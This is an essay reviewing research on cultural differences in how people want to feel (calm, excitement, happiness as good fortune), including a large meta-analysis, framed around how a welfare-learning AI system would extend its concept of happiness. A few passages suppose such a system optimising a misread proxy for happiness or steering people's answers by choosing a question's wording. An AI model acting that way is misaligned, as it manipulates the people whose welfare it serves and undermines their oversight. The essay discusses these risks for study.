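# Calm, Excitement and Good Fortune: Cultural Differences in Happiness and What a Welfare-Learning System Should Extend

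## The question and the concepts it needs

People in different cultures differ in how they would like to feel and in what they take happiness to be. Some would rather feel excited and others calm, and in many languages the word for happiness also means luck or good fortune. Psychologists and linguists study these differences, which also matter in practice for AI systems that learn what is good for people and act on it. Such a system needs some conception of happiness and will eventually have to apply it to cases where nobody has yet judged what happiness would be.

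Suppose such a system has learned what "doing well" looks like from a very large number of people, who over some years told it which lives, days and moments were going well. In most of the cases they approved, the person was in good spirits, fairly relaxed and not especially unlucky. The system then becomes able to produce states in which no one has ever lived: serenity that lasts for decades without interruption, elation that never wears off, or circumstances so favourable that a person succeeds at everything they attempt. Each resembles the approved cases in one respect and differs from them in others, and the people who made the judgements never considered any of them. Should the system make people serene, elated or fortunate in these ways?

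The answer depends partly on what people in different places want and what they mean by happiness, which surveys, experiments and dictionaries can help establish. It also depends on which of their ideas a system ought to extend to new situations, which no survey can settle. The terms for describing what people want come mostly from psychology, and those for extending a concept to new situations come from research on AI.

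### A map of feelings

Psychologists commonly describe feelings along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how activated or quiet a feeling is, independent of whether it is pleasant. (The word has no special sexual sense here: terror is high in arousal and drowsiness is low.)

Psychologists use these two dimensions to arrange feelings in a circle called the affective circumplex, "affect" being their general word for feelings. Valence runs from unpleasant on the left to pleasant on the right, and arousal runs from quiet at the bottom to activated at the top. "Happy" is at the far right, purely pleasant and neither very activated nor very quiet. "Excited" is at the upper right, near "enthusiastic" and "elated", and "calm" is at the lower right, near "peaceful" and "serene". On the unpleasant side, "fearful" is at the upper left, as activated as excitement,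 and "dull" is at the lower left, as quiet as calm. Tsai (2024), in *Investigating Culture and Emotion*, places surprise at the top, idleness at the bottom and sadness at the far left, opposite happiness. According to Chim, Hogan and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing Calm Enhances Enjoyment of Calming (vs. Exciting) Amusement Park Rides*, people across cultures organise feelings along these two dimensions, which allows researchers to compare different countries' answers about calm.

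Excited states are pleasant feelings of high arousal, such as enthusiasm, and research papers label them HAP, for high-arousal positive. Calm states are pleasant feelings of low arousal, such as serenity, and are labeled LAP, for low-arousal positive. The two have the same valence on the map, so a system that has learned only that people want to feel good, and nothing about arousal, has no basis for favoring either.

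The term "positive affect" adds to the confusion. The psychologists Watson and Tellegen drew the same circle in 1985 with its axes turned by 45 degrees, and gave that name to the axis that runs from "sluggish" to "excited". In their usage, happiness is not an example of positive affect, because it is pleasant without being highly activated. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, complain that many of their colleagues take the term to cover every pleasant feeling. Calm lies at a right angle to the turned axis, so a serene person should score near the middle of it. A system that learned from psychological data and mistook a high score for well-being in general would push everybody towards enthusiasm.

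### How people feel and how they would like to feel

Actual affect is how a person usually feels, and ideal affect is how that person would ideally like to feel. If a commuter spends most days on edge but would like most of them to be peaceful, nervousness is a large part of his actual affect and peacefulness is part of his ideal affect. Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2015) match actual affect to the question "How am I feeling?" and ideal affect to the question "Is this a good feeling?", which makes ideal affect a standard against which people measure what they feel. The distinction is the starting point of Affect Valuation Theory, Tsai's account of how culture and temperament shape actual and ideal affect.

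Researchers usually measure both with a questionnaire called the Affect Valuation Index, which Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*. It lists feelings from every part of the map. People rate how much they actually feel each one in a typical week, from 1 (not at all, or never) to 5 (an extreme amount, or all the time), and then how much they would ideally like to feel it.

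Small changes in the question change what the answers measure. Before this questionnaire existed, Eid and Diener studied desired feelings by asking people how "appropriate or desirable" it was to have various emotions, but a person can think an emotion appropriate without wanting more of it. The answers also depend on the period the question covers. Tsai (2017), in *Ideal affect in daily life*, separates what people want to feel on average from what they want to feel at a given moment. Chim and colleagues illustrate the momentary kind by distinguishing feeling calm on a Ferris wheel from wanting to feel calm on it. Someone may want to feel calm on average but excited on Saturday, so a system that had learned only the weekly average would be wrong about Saturday.

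When researchers compare two groups on such a scale, they often report an effect size. Effect size d is the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. Suppose that one group's ratings of how much they would like to feel excited average 3.9, that another group's average 3.5, and that the standard deviation within each group is 0.8. Then

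d = (3.9 − 3.5) / 0.8 = 0.5.

With a standard deviation of 0.4, the same gap of 0.4 points would give a d of 1. At a d of 0.5, if ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the first group score above the second group's average. But a person drawn at random from the first group has a higher rating than one drawn at random from the second only about 64 per cent of the time. A d of 0.5 is therefore a real difference between groups but a poor guide to any single member, so a system told what "the Japanese" or "the Americans" want could easily be wrong about a particular person.

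### Happiness as a feeling and happiness as fortune

A conception of happiness is what a person or language community takes happiness to be. On the feeling reading, happiness is a pleasant inner state. On the fortune reading, it is good luck or favourable external conditions, a sense that dictionaries in many languages record. A farmer whose harvest is in, debts are paid and children are healthy, but who is too gloomy by temperament to enjoy any of it, is happy on the fortune reading and unhappy on the feeling reading. A neighbour who is cheerful in the middle of a ruinous year is happy only on the feeling reading.

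We usually don't have to choose between the feeling and fortune readings of happiness, because good fortune tends to make people feel good. The online essay *Reward splintering for AI design* combines the two in a sample definition of happiness as a sense of well-being, joy or contentment that people feel when they are "successful, or safe, or lucky". This definition treats luck as a cause of happiness, whereas on the fortune reading the luck is itself the happiness, whatever feeling follows.

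Serenity and elation are feelings that differ in arousal, but good fortune is not a feeling. Choosing between either of them and good fortune therefore means deciding whether happiness is a feeling at all. A questionnaire on ideal affect lists only feelings, so it can inform the choice between serenity and elation but not the decision about whether happiness is a feeling. A respondent who thinks that happiness consists in a thriving household has no way to say so on the form.

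### What the system learns from

A welfare-learning system is an AI system that infers what is good for people from their judgements, choices or words and acts on what it infers. Judgements include survey answers, approvals of described lives and users' ratings of conversations. Choices include the holidays people book and the doctors they pick. Words include what people have written about good and bad lives, from novels to dictionary entries. These sources can favour different conceptions of happiness even when they come from the same population. A rating left straight after a conversation mostly reflects a passing feeling, whereas proverbs and old definitions may preserve the sense of happiness as good fortune long after everyday speech has moved towards using the word for a feeling.

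The ordinary range is the set of situations from which the system's evidence about welfare comes. For the system imagined at the start, it consists of the lives, days and moments that people judged. An extension is a rule that agrees with a concept's use in the ordinary range and also gives verdicts outside it. Some extensions are trivial. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a car painted a new colour, which is still a car, and no other answer is plausible. He contrasts this with changes so deep that it is unclear what to do with the old concept.

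In between, several extensions can fit the same evidence, and a learning system may settle on one for reasons unrelated to what people meant. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine a program learning to tell wolves from foxes using pictures in which every wolf stands on snow and every fox on grass. The easiest rule is to separate white backgrounds from green ones, which sorts every picture correctly but would label a wolf on grass a fox. A welfare-learning system could make the same kind of mistake if most of the people doing well in its examples were also lively. It might then take "doing well" to mean "lively", and few of its examples would expose the mistake.

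### When a concept comes apart

Model splintering happens when a concept breaks down because features that used to occur together no longer do so in new situations. Death is an example. According to Franklin and colleagues, people before the twentieth century defined death as the stopping of the heart. This worked because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain, and was the easiest of the three to check. Heart surgery changed this, because a patient's heart can stop during an operation and the patient can be up and about the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for multiple killings. Doctors adopted brain death as the general criterion, and they will have to change it again if medicine ever learns to rebuild brains.

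*Reward splintering for AI design* applies the idea to happiness, using a simple system whose users click either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". The system's reward, the quantity it tries to maximize, is the happy click. The system later begins to register whether users smile, and finds that smiles and happy clicks almost always coincide, so in the data so far it makes little difference which of the two the reward tracks. The difference matters when a smiling user leaves without clicking anything or a bored user clicks at random, and past clicks don't settle whether the system should pursue smiles or clicks.

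According to the essay, people can divide happiness however they find useful as long as it is only a descriptive label. Someone might say that a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, has a condition that deserves a separate name. But when happiness is also a system's goal, the system no longer protects whatever falls outside the label and can sacrifice it freely to other aims. If a system concluded that only excited states were true happiness, it would have no reason of its own to leave anybody's serenity alone.

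Concept extrapolation is the task of carrying a concept over to situations where it has splintered. Franklin and colleagues ask that the extended concept keep as much of the old meaning as possible, and the essay on reward splintering lists some ways to do this. A system can look at why people cared about the concept, or use their broader preferences for such things as consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. It can also ask them or, where several extensions remain plausible, pursue a cautious mixture. Asking is less useful once a system can predict the answer each wording will get, because it can then in effect choose the answer by choosing the wording. With happiness this would take little skill, because asking what is "appropriate" already gets quite different answers from asking what is "ideal".

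Looking at why people care is the most attractive of these methods, but it also most easily assumes the disputed point. The essay holds that people "clearly value" happiness as an inner state, so when smiles and feelings don't match, the system should follow the feelings. This is a convincing reason to choose feelings over smiles, but using it to choose feelings over good fortune assumes that happiness is a feeling, which someone who thinks of the prosperous farmer as a happy man would not accept.

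Franklin and colleagues also hold that every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features and can therefore splinter. A philosopher who takes happiness to be a single felt quality, the pleasantness of experience, would reject this claim for happiness and regard smiles, clicks and good luck as only signs or causes of it. That philosopher would still have to choose between serenity and elation, because the two can be equally pleasant on the map of feelings.

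Within the ordinary range, we seldom have to choose between calm, excitement and good circumstances. Contented people are usually somewhat cheerful, somewhat relaxed and not dogged by misfortune, so rules that favour any one of the three will favour most of the same lives, as even a very simple numerical model can show. Outside that range, the rules favour different worlds. A small d between two cultures is little reassurance here, because it measures how far apart their members are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system in the example can produce states well beyond what anyone had in mind when choosing a 5.

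## Surveys of how people want to feel

Much of what psychologists know about the feelings people want comes from research that Jeanne Tsai of Stanford University and her colleagues began in the early 2000s. It started from a disagreement between psychologists, who had evidence that people partly inherit their emotional lives, and anthropologists, who described emotion as something cultures construct. In *Affect Valuation*, an early account of this work, Tsai suggested that the two sides were studying different things, since psychologists mostly measured the feelings people have and anthropologists mostly described the feelings people value.

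Affect Valuation Theory turns this suggestion into three premises. The first is that ideal affect and actual affect are distinct, so the moods a person would choose need not be the moods that person usually has. The second is that culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect, while temperament shapes actual affect more than ideal affect. The third is that people act, knowingly or not, to bring about the feelings they consider ideal. Surveys can test the first two premises, but the third needs evidence about behaviour.

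The theory also predicts that Americans will value excitement and East Asians will value calm. According to Tsai, American culture encourages people to change their surroundings and other people to suit their own wishes, and excitement helps them act. East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others and to circumstances, and calm helps them do this by suspending action and widening their attention to what is happening around them.

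To test this, Tsai and her colleagues wrote the Affect Valuation Index, a questionnaire on which people rate each feeling twice, once as they have it and once as they would like to have it. The words for excited states include "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated", and those for calm states include "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed". Because both ratings use the same words and five-point scale, a researcher can subtract one from the other.

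The top point of the scale means both "an extreme amount" and "all the time", so a person who marks 5 for "calm" may want to be deeply calm now and then, or mildly relaxed all day. The two wishes seldom conflict in ordinary life, and psychologists comparing averages can ignore the difference. But a welfare-learning system that could provide either one would have to distinguish between them.

### The original finding

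Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung published the first tests in 2006. In the first study, European Americans valued excited states more, and calm states less, than East Asian Americans did. The second study compared European Americans, Chinese Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. European Americans again valued excitement more and calm less than the Hong Kong participants, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how excited or calm they actually felt. Psychologists have since often described this result as a contrast between Americans who want excitement and East Asians who want calm.

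Tsai and colleagues report that the Chinese Americans in the second study valued excitement as much as European Americans did and valued calm more than the Hong Kong Chinese did. If families simply shifted from an East Asian pattern of ideal affect to an American one as they settled in the United States, Chinese Americans should have fallen between the other two groups on both. They suggested that immigrant parents may have passed on more traditional ideas than people in Hong Kong still held.

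European Americans valued excitement more than calm in the first study, which Tsai's team ran before the attacks of September 2001, but valued the two about equally in the second. The researchers noticed this apparent shift toward calm at the time, and could check it with data they gathered over the next twenty years.

### Pooling two decades of answers

In December 2025 Tsai and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, in *Psychological Bulletin*. They searched 12,533 records, found 103 reports that had suitably measured ideal affect, and asked the researchers for their data. They also requested unpublished data through scientific societies' mailing lists. The final pool held 124 datasets from 88 reports, 18 of them unpublished, covering 31,034 people. Researchers had collected the data between January 2002 and February 2023, which would exclude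 the first of the 2006 studies.

Tsai and colleagues collected every participant's individual answers and recalculated the averages, instead of combining published averages as most meta-analyses do. Published averages would have worked badly because few of the studies had set out to compare cultures, many reported only part of what they had measured, and different teams had used different lists of words. Tsai and colleagues converted seven-point scales to five points, kept the words that the most people had rated, and sorted the participants by culture. The resulting sample had 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans, and 8,321 East Asians from mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

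Participants in the same study tend to resemble one another because one team recruited them in one place and in one way. The analysts therefore treated each study as a cluster and estimated from the data how strongly answers within a cluster were correlated. Treating 20,000 people as independent pieces of evidence would have greatly overstated the precision of the results.

Pooling individual data can also reduce publication bias. Journals prefer striking results, so published studies of a cultural difference tend to exaggerate it. Many of the teams in this pool had used the questionnaire to study something else, such as depression, sport tourism or parenting, so they had little reason to publish or withhold their data based on how Japanese and American averages compared. However, Tsai and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, so each result may depend on their analytic choices.

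The most important of those choices concerns response style, the habits people bring to rating scales. Some cultural groups tend to stay near the middle of a scale and others use its ends. If Americans mark 5 where Japanese people with the same wish mark 4, the averages will differ even though the wishes do not. Tsai and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each answer relative to the person's own average, a procedure called ipsatizing. For each person they took the mean m and the standard deviation s of all that person's ratings, and replaced each rating x with

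z = (x − m) / s.

Suppose that one woman rates how much she would like to feel excited, calm, surprised and dull as 5, 3, 3 and 1, and another answers 4, 3, 3 and 2. Both have a mean of 3, but the first woman's standard deviation is 1.41 and the second's is 0.71. Subtracting each woman's mean from her excitement rating and dividing by her standard deviation gives both a score of 1.41. The procedure therefore treats the two women as having the same preferences, with the second using the rating scale more cautiously.

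After this correction, every person's scores average zero, so they can't show that one person wants more of every feeling than another. If the second woman really did have milder wishes overall, the correction removes a real difference. A relative score for calm also depends on the other words in the list, so a group that gives higher ratings to dullness or sadness will have lower relative scores for calm and excitement, even if it rates those two the same as other groups do.

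### Actual and ideal affect

The pooled data strongly support the distinction between actual affect (how people usually feel) and ideal affect (how they would like to feel). On the five-point scale, the average rating for calm states was 3.06 for actual affect and 3.95 for ideal affect. For excited states, the averages were 2.76 and 3.54. People's actual and ideal ratings were also only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.44 for excited states and 0.28 for calm ones. At 0.28, how calm people usually feel accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how calm they would like to be. A system that assumed people want the moods they usually have would therefore learn very little about the calm they want.

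The evidence also supports the premise about culture, with an exception that matters for the study of happiness. Averaged over the comparisons between the three groups, the effect size d for excited and calm states was 0.18 for ideal affect and 0.06 for actual affect. *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* gives results for all eight regions of the map of feelings. The cultural gap is wider in ideal than in actual affect for six regions, and about the same in both for quiet states such as idleness. But for happiness in the narrow sense, covered by the words "happy", "content" and "satisfied", the gap is wider in actual affect. European Americans and East Asians differed by a d of 0.20 in how much they wanted these feelings and by 0.37 in how much they had them.

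Tsai and colleagues left the claim about temperament aside, because only a few studies have tested it.

### Excitement

European Americans wanted excited states more than East Asians did (d = 0.32). East Asian Americans came in between, 0.11 below European Americans and 0.22 above East Asians. The gap between European Americans and East Asians appeared in studies by Tsai's team and by others, among students and other adults, and in published and unpublished data. The wish for excitement stayed level over the two decades in all three groups, so the gap showed no sign of narrowing. These results support the part of the 2006 claim that concerns excitement.

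How much does a d of 0.32 tell us about two particular people? If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, simple formulas answer the question. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The two curves lie d standard deviations apart and cross halfway between their centres, so the proportion of their area that they share is

2Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(−0.16) ≈ 0.87.

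To compare two random individuals, we need the distribution of the difference between their scores. This difference has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because two independent sources of variation add up. The chance that a random European American scores above a random East Asian is therefore

Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.226) ≈ 0.59.

The two groups' scores for ideal excitement overlap by about 87 per cent. A randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would score above one from the other group about 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Someone using only that score to guess which of two equally large groups a person belonged to would be right about 56 per cent of the time. These figures are approximate because they assume that scores follow a bell curve, but the scale stops at 5 and many people mark 4 or 5.

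### Calm

In the pooled data, European Americans wanted calm states more than East Asians did, the opposite of the 2006 finding. The gap was very small, with a d of 0.15 and an overlap of about 94 per cent between the two groups.

The gap is also much less robust across analyses than the one for excitement. The table gives effect sizes for the comparison between European Americans and East Asians under three methods. In the main analysis, Tsai and colleagues used relative scores and adjusted for actual affect, so they compared people who felt a given state to the same degree. The second analysis used raw ratings with the same adjustment, and the third used relative scores without the adjustment.

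| Ideal affect | Group with the higher average | Main analysis | Unscaled ratings | No adjustment for actual affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited states | European Americans | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Calm states | European Americans | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | East Asians | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | East Asians | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

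The gap for excitement hardly changes with the method, but the gap for calm ranges from 0.30 to a difference that chance could explain. Adjusting for how calm people already feel matters because East Asians report feeling slightly calmer than European Americans, and people who feel calmer tend to want a little more calm. After this adjustment, East Asians' wish for calm looks somewhat weaker. In studies by Tsai's team the two groups wanted calm equally, while in studies by other teams European Americans wanted it more. It seems fair to conclude that East Asians as a group no longer report a stronger wish for calm, but it is less certain that European Americans now do.

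All three groups rated calm above excitement. In relative scores, European Americans averaged 0.98 for calm and 0.68 for excitement, East Asian Americans 1.01 and 0.63, and East Asians 0.92 and 0.53. The gap between calm and excitement among European Americans (0.30) is twice the gap in excitement between European Americans and East Asians (0.15).

Part of the original contrast remains. East Asians preferred calm to excitement by 0.39, a slightly wider margin than the American 0.30. They still value calm slightly more in the sense of ranking it further above excitement, but not in the sense of wanting more of it than Americans do. A system that had learned only that "East Asians value calm more" couldn't distinguish these two meanings, which lead to different choices when it can give a person more calm without taking away any excitement.

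The change was probably on the American side. Among European Americans, the wish for calm rose by about 0.009 points per year of data collection. Over twenty years this comes to 0.18 points on the five-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Tsai and colleagues found no significant change among East Asians or East Asian Americans. The evidence is thin, though. The confidence interval for the American trend runs from 0.001 to 0.017, and the test of whether the three groups' trends differ narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Different people also answered each year, so the trend may partly reflect changes in who took part.

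Tsai and colleagues offer two explanations. Americans have lived through terrorist attacks, financial crises, gun violence and political polarisation, and over the same period European Americans reported feeling less calm, less excited and more hostile, nervous or fearful. People may want calm more when they have less of it. Americans have also taken up meditation in growing numbers and may have learned to value calm through it. If Americans want calm as relief from stress, the wish might fade once the stress had gone, and a welfare-learning system that kept adding calm would be serving a need that no longer existed. If they have come to see calm as a better way to live, the wish would last.

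It is also unclear how deep the change goes. In trust games, where players decide how much money to give a partner, European Americans still don't favour calm partners over excited ones.

### Can the scales be compared at all?

Comparing two groups' average ratings assumes that the same rating means the same thing in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement equivalence and test it in steps. They assume that a single wish for excited states underlies a person's ratings of "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated", and estimate how each rating depends on that wish.

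Comparing ratings across groups is like comparing readings from two thermometers. If a ten-degree rise moves both by ten marks, they have the same units, and we can compare changes in temperature even if one always reads two degrees too high. To compare the temperatures themselves, we also need both to start from the same zero. Ratings have the same units when a given increase in how strongly people want a feeling raises each rating by the same amount in every group. They also have the same zero when people in different groups who want the feeling equally strongly give, on average, the same rating.

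Tsai and colleagues tested sixteen scales, one each for actual and ideal affect in the eight regions of the map. With unscaled ratings, all but one of the scales passed the test for equal units across cultural groups, and that one narrowly failed. Only five passed the stricter test, which also requires the same zero. The researchers attributed this to response style. A Japanese woman and an American woman who both want a good deal of excitement may mark 3 and 4 respectively, simply because the Japanese woman avoids the upper part of scales.

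Equal units are enough for comparing relationships, such as whether the wish for calm falls with age faster in Hong Kong than in Ohio, because a constant error in the starting point doesn't affect a slope. Comparing the level of a wish requires the stricter kind of equivalence, which researchers don't have for most of these scales. This is why Tsai and colleagues used relative scores to compare group averages, and the similar pattern in the unscaled ratings is reassuring.

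According to *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, however, the relative scores for ideal excitement fail even the test of equal units. Forcing the units to be equal should worsen the fit of the statistical model by less than 0.01, but for ideal excitement it worsened the fit by 0.028. So the scale behind the best-supported finding in this literature works somewhat differently for Americans and East Asians.

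The cultural gap in excitement comes largely from answers to one word. European Americans had higher relative scores than East Asians for all three words, but the difference was 0.33 for "excited" (d of about 0.5) and only 0.10 each for "enthusiastic" and "elated" (d of about 0.15). Americans may especially prize the state that "excited" names, or the word's translations into Chinese, Japanese and Korean may have slightly different connotations, perhaps of agitation. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

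The difference between the two groups varied across the words for calm. European Americans scored 0.13 higher than East Asians on "calm" and 0.01 higher on "relaxed", but 0.02 lower on "peaceful". The reversal of the 2006 finding therefore comes almost entirely from the word "calm".

Comparing ratings within one person avoids part of the problem, since someone who shies away from high numbers will do so for both "calm" and "excited". The finding that all three groups prefer calm states to excited ones is in this respect among the safer results, but it still depends on the words in the list. European Americans rated "enthusiastic" (3.96) and "calm" (3.94) almost the same. Their preference for calm states comes from their high rating of "peaceful" (4.15) and low rating of "elated" (3.33). Perhaps few people want to spend an average week elated, and a list with "lively" instead might have produced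 a smaller difference.

### Differences inside the groups

Some East Asian groups differ more from each other than East Asians as a whole differ from European Americans. South Koreans wanted excited states more than Japanese people did, with a d of 0.85, more than two and a half times the gap of 0.32 between East Asians and European Americans. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, the two distributions overlap by about 67 per cent, and a random South Korean has a 73 per cent chance of wanting excitement more than a random Japanese person. The relative averages were 0.28 for Japan, 0.53 for China (including Hong Kong), 0.59 for Taiwan and 0.64 for South Korea. The South Korean figure is close to the European American figure of 0.68, but the two come from separate analyses and are only roughly comparable.

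Tsai and colleagues had predicted that South Koreans would stand out, because the country has a large American military presence and many Christians, and earlier work had found that Christianity emphasises excited states more than Buddhism does. They had no measure to test this explanation. The South Korean average for calm was the lowest of the four, but individual answers varied so much that it did not differ significantly from the others.

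These differences affect the headline d of 0.32, which depends on the mix of people researchers happened to recruit. Chinese participants, most of them from Hong Kong, make up just over half of the East Asian group, Japanese participants about a quarter, and South Koreans about 7 per cent. More Japanese participants would have widened the gap with European Americans, and more South Koreans would have narrowed it. Researchers did not choose the mix to represent East Asia.

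Age, gender and social status also matter, in some cases as much as culture. The wish for excited states falls with age in all three groups by about 0.006 points a year, or 0.3 points between the ages of 20 and 70. That is about the same as the gap between European Americans and East Asians on the same unscaled ratings. The surveys did not follow the same people over time, so the pattern may reflect differences between generations. The wish for calm did not change with age among European Americans and declined slightly among East Asians and East Asian Americans, which contradicts the common idea that people everywhere want more calm as they age.

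Women wanted calm states more than men did in all three groups, by 0.063 in relative scores, which is as large as the difference between European Americans and East Asians. East Asian women wanted excited states more than East Asian men did, East Asian American women wanted them less than East Asian American men did, and European American men and women did not differ.

People who placed themselves lower on a five-step ladder of income or social standing wanted calm more, by 0.037 points for each step. People with higher status were slightly more tolerant of unpleasant states, both quiet and activated, but status was unrelated to how much people wanted excitement. Tsai and colleagues had expected people with less money to value calm more because they depend on and adjust to one another more. They also mention that poorer people may want calm because they are more tired and stressed. The data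 can't distinguish between these explanations, and only about a quarter of participants reported their status.

If cultural differences justify giving people different kinds of happiness, then equally large differences between women and men, or between young and old people, should too. But hardly anyone would want a system to make women calmer because women as a group rate calm 0.063 higher than men do.

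### Wanting as much pleasure as possible

The largest cultural gaps in the pooled data involve unpleasant feelings more than calm or excitement. East Asians gave higher ideal ratings than European Americans to being dull, sleepy or sluggish (d = 0.51), and somewhat higher ones to being hostile, nervous or fearful. Tsai and colleagues also subtracted each person's average ideal rating for unpleasant feelings from their average for pleasant ones. European Americans scored 1.83 on this measure, East Asian Americans 1.82 and East Asians 1.59, with a d of 0.48 between European Americans and East Asians. Sims and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2015 among European Americans, Chinese Americans and Chinese people in Beijing and Hong Kong.

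Response style is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, since people who avoid the ends of a scale will automatically show a smaller distance between what they want and what they don't. The gap is larger in the unscaled ratings (d = 0.60), but most of it remains when ratings are scored relative to each person's own average and spread.

On the five-point scale, East Asians' average wish for dull and sleepy states was 1.76, between "not at all" and "a small amount of the time", against 1.42 for European Americans. East Asians seem more willing to accept some unpleasant feeling in a good life, though this does not mean they want to be miserable. For a system that learns welfare, this may be the most important difference. If the system concluded that an ideal life contains no unpleasant feeling, and could bring that about, it would satisfy the European American answers better than the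 East Asian ones.

A larger survey supports the same conclusion. *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of 13,546 people in 61 countries by the psychologist Kuba Krys of the Polish Academy of Sciences and his colleagues. Participants rated how far they agreed, for example, that happiness is the most important goal in life, or that one should strive to be happy at every moment. The researchers then scored each country's cultural distance from the United States, based on factors including individualism, religious values and democratic history. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less its people endorsed maximising happiness, and the pattern held after accounting for age and gender.

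Krys and his colleagues call the maximising of happiness a "WEIRD" way of living, after the acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Their finding supports the claim that people in countries more distant from the United States agree less with this goal, but not that they reject it. Country averages can follow a very regular pattern even when individuals within each country differ widely. Because distance from the United States combines several differences, the pattern cannot show whether individualism, religion or politics is responsible. Most of the participants were university students, who may be more Westernised than their compatriots. If so, the true differences between countries are probably larger.

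The survey also doesn't show what people had in mind when they declined to put happiness first. Dolan mentions social harmony, family duty and the ability to withstand hardship as things they might value more. Someone who ranks family duty above happiness may take happiness to be a pleasant feeling and think that other things matter more. Someone else may think that happiness is having a family in good order, and object only to chasing the feeling. The two would mark the same number despite having different conceptions of happiness.

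The Gallup World Poll, which interviews adults in most of the world's countries, asked whether people would rather live a calm life or an exciting one. The *World Happiness Report 2022* published the results, and most people worldwide chose calm. This agrees with the pooled questionnaires, in which every group rated calm above excitement, and a choice between two options isn't affected by the habits people bring to rating scales. But a calm life is different from a calm feeling. For someone who has lived through war, debt or a violent marriage, a calm life is one without these things, so some people who chose calm may have been wishing for good fortune in their circumstances.

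### Who is missing

The 31,034 people in the pooled data are not representative of the world's population. About 52 per cent answered in the United States and another 3 per cent in Canada. A quarter answered in East Asia, where Hong Kong, a city of about seven and a half million, contributed more than twice as many people as mainland China. Latin America contributed 1,105 people, from Brazil, Mexico and Colombia, and Africa contributed 208, all in Ghana. Tsai and colleagues list no data from India but say they are now collecting some.

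The cultural comparisons leave out a third of the participants in the pool. Germans, Israelis, Brazilians, Black Americans and Latino Americans are all classed as "Other", either because there were too few of them or because earlier studies had not compared their groups. The American figures in this literature are therefore for European Americans, and don't show how much excitement or calm Black or Latino Americans would like to feel.

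The participants were also young, with an average age of 26, and about 61 per cent came from samples of university students. Fewer than 1 per cent came from clinical samples, so the data include almost nobody recruited because of a disorder such as depression. Data on how such people want to feel would be among the first things a system concerned with welfare needs.

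## Experiments, choices and media images

A welfare-learning system will often have no questionnaires in which people say what they want to feel, so it will have to infer this from behaviour, such as which doctor people pick, what music they put on and whom they trust with money. If people act to bring about the feelings they consider ideal, as Affect Valuation Theory holds, their choices should reflect the same ideals as their questionnaire answers. Testing this also means asking where the ideals come from, because an ideal that depends on a person's circumstances may change when those circumstances do.

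### Influencing and adjusting

Tsai explains the cultural gap by linking excitement with influencing other people and calm with adjusting to them. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) tested this explanation in *Influence and Adjustment Goals* with a survey and three experiments on students at leading universities in the United States and Hong Kong.

In the survey, 225 European Americans, 198 Asian Americans and 145 Hong Kong Chinese rated how much they cared about goals such as having an impact on others or going along with what others want. European Americans cared much more about influence than Hong Kong students did (d = 1.08) and less about adjustment (d = 0.66). They also wanted excited states more and calm states less, but these differences in ideal affect were smaller (d = 0.27 and 0.39). Controlling for influence goals halved the gap in excitement, and what remained was no longer statistically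 significant. Adjustment goals accounted for only about a quarter of the gap in calm. They didn't explain why Asian Americans wanted calm more than European Americans did, since the two groups cared equally about adjusting. A survey also can't show whether goals shape ideal affect or the reverse.

In the first experiment, the researchers put 90 women in pairs from the same cultural group. Both women had the same sixteen cards with geometric figures on them. One woman, the leader, chose twelve cards, arranged them in the order that made most sense to her and described them one by one so that her partner, the matcher, could reproduce the order. After eight cards, the experimenter interrupted and asked both women how they felt and how they would ideally like to feel. Leaders wanted excited states more than matchers did (d = 0.45). Matchers wanted calm states more than leaders did (d = 0.35),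 but that difference could be due to chance.

The word "leader" may itself suggest energy, so in the next experiment, with 94 women, the researchers called the roles A and B. Each woman also arranged the cards her own way first, so the adjuster had to break up that arrangement to follow her partner's. This time both effects were significant, with a d of 0.45 for excitement and 0.39 for calm. In both experiments the roles had no significant effect on how excited or calm the women actually felt, and the three cultural groups responded alike.

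A card game therefore changed the wish for excitement by more than the gap of 0.32 between European Americans and East Asians in the pooled surveys. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the game concerned the present moment and the surveys a typical week. The evidence is also fragile, because the analyses rest on 45 and 47 pairs and the three significant effects on the wished-for feelings all have p-values of about 0.04. A few different pairs could have made these effects nonsignificant. The researchers had also dropped people whose scores lay far from their group's average, which tends to enlarge d. Every woman either led or matched, so it is unclear whether leading raises the wish for excitement or matching lowers it.

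The last experiment gave a much clearer result. The researchers told 140 men and women that they would build an object out of blocks with a partner, who did not exist. Some expected to give the instructions and others to follow them. While they waited, each chose between two music discs, one with a surfer on the cover and reviews promising high energy, the other with a man meditating above a bay. The odds of choosing the surfing disc were 3.59 times higher among those preparing to give instructions. If half of the followers had chosen it, for example, about 78 per cent of the instructors would have done so. The odds were also 2.70 times higher for European Americans than for Hong Kong Chinese, whatever their role.

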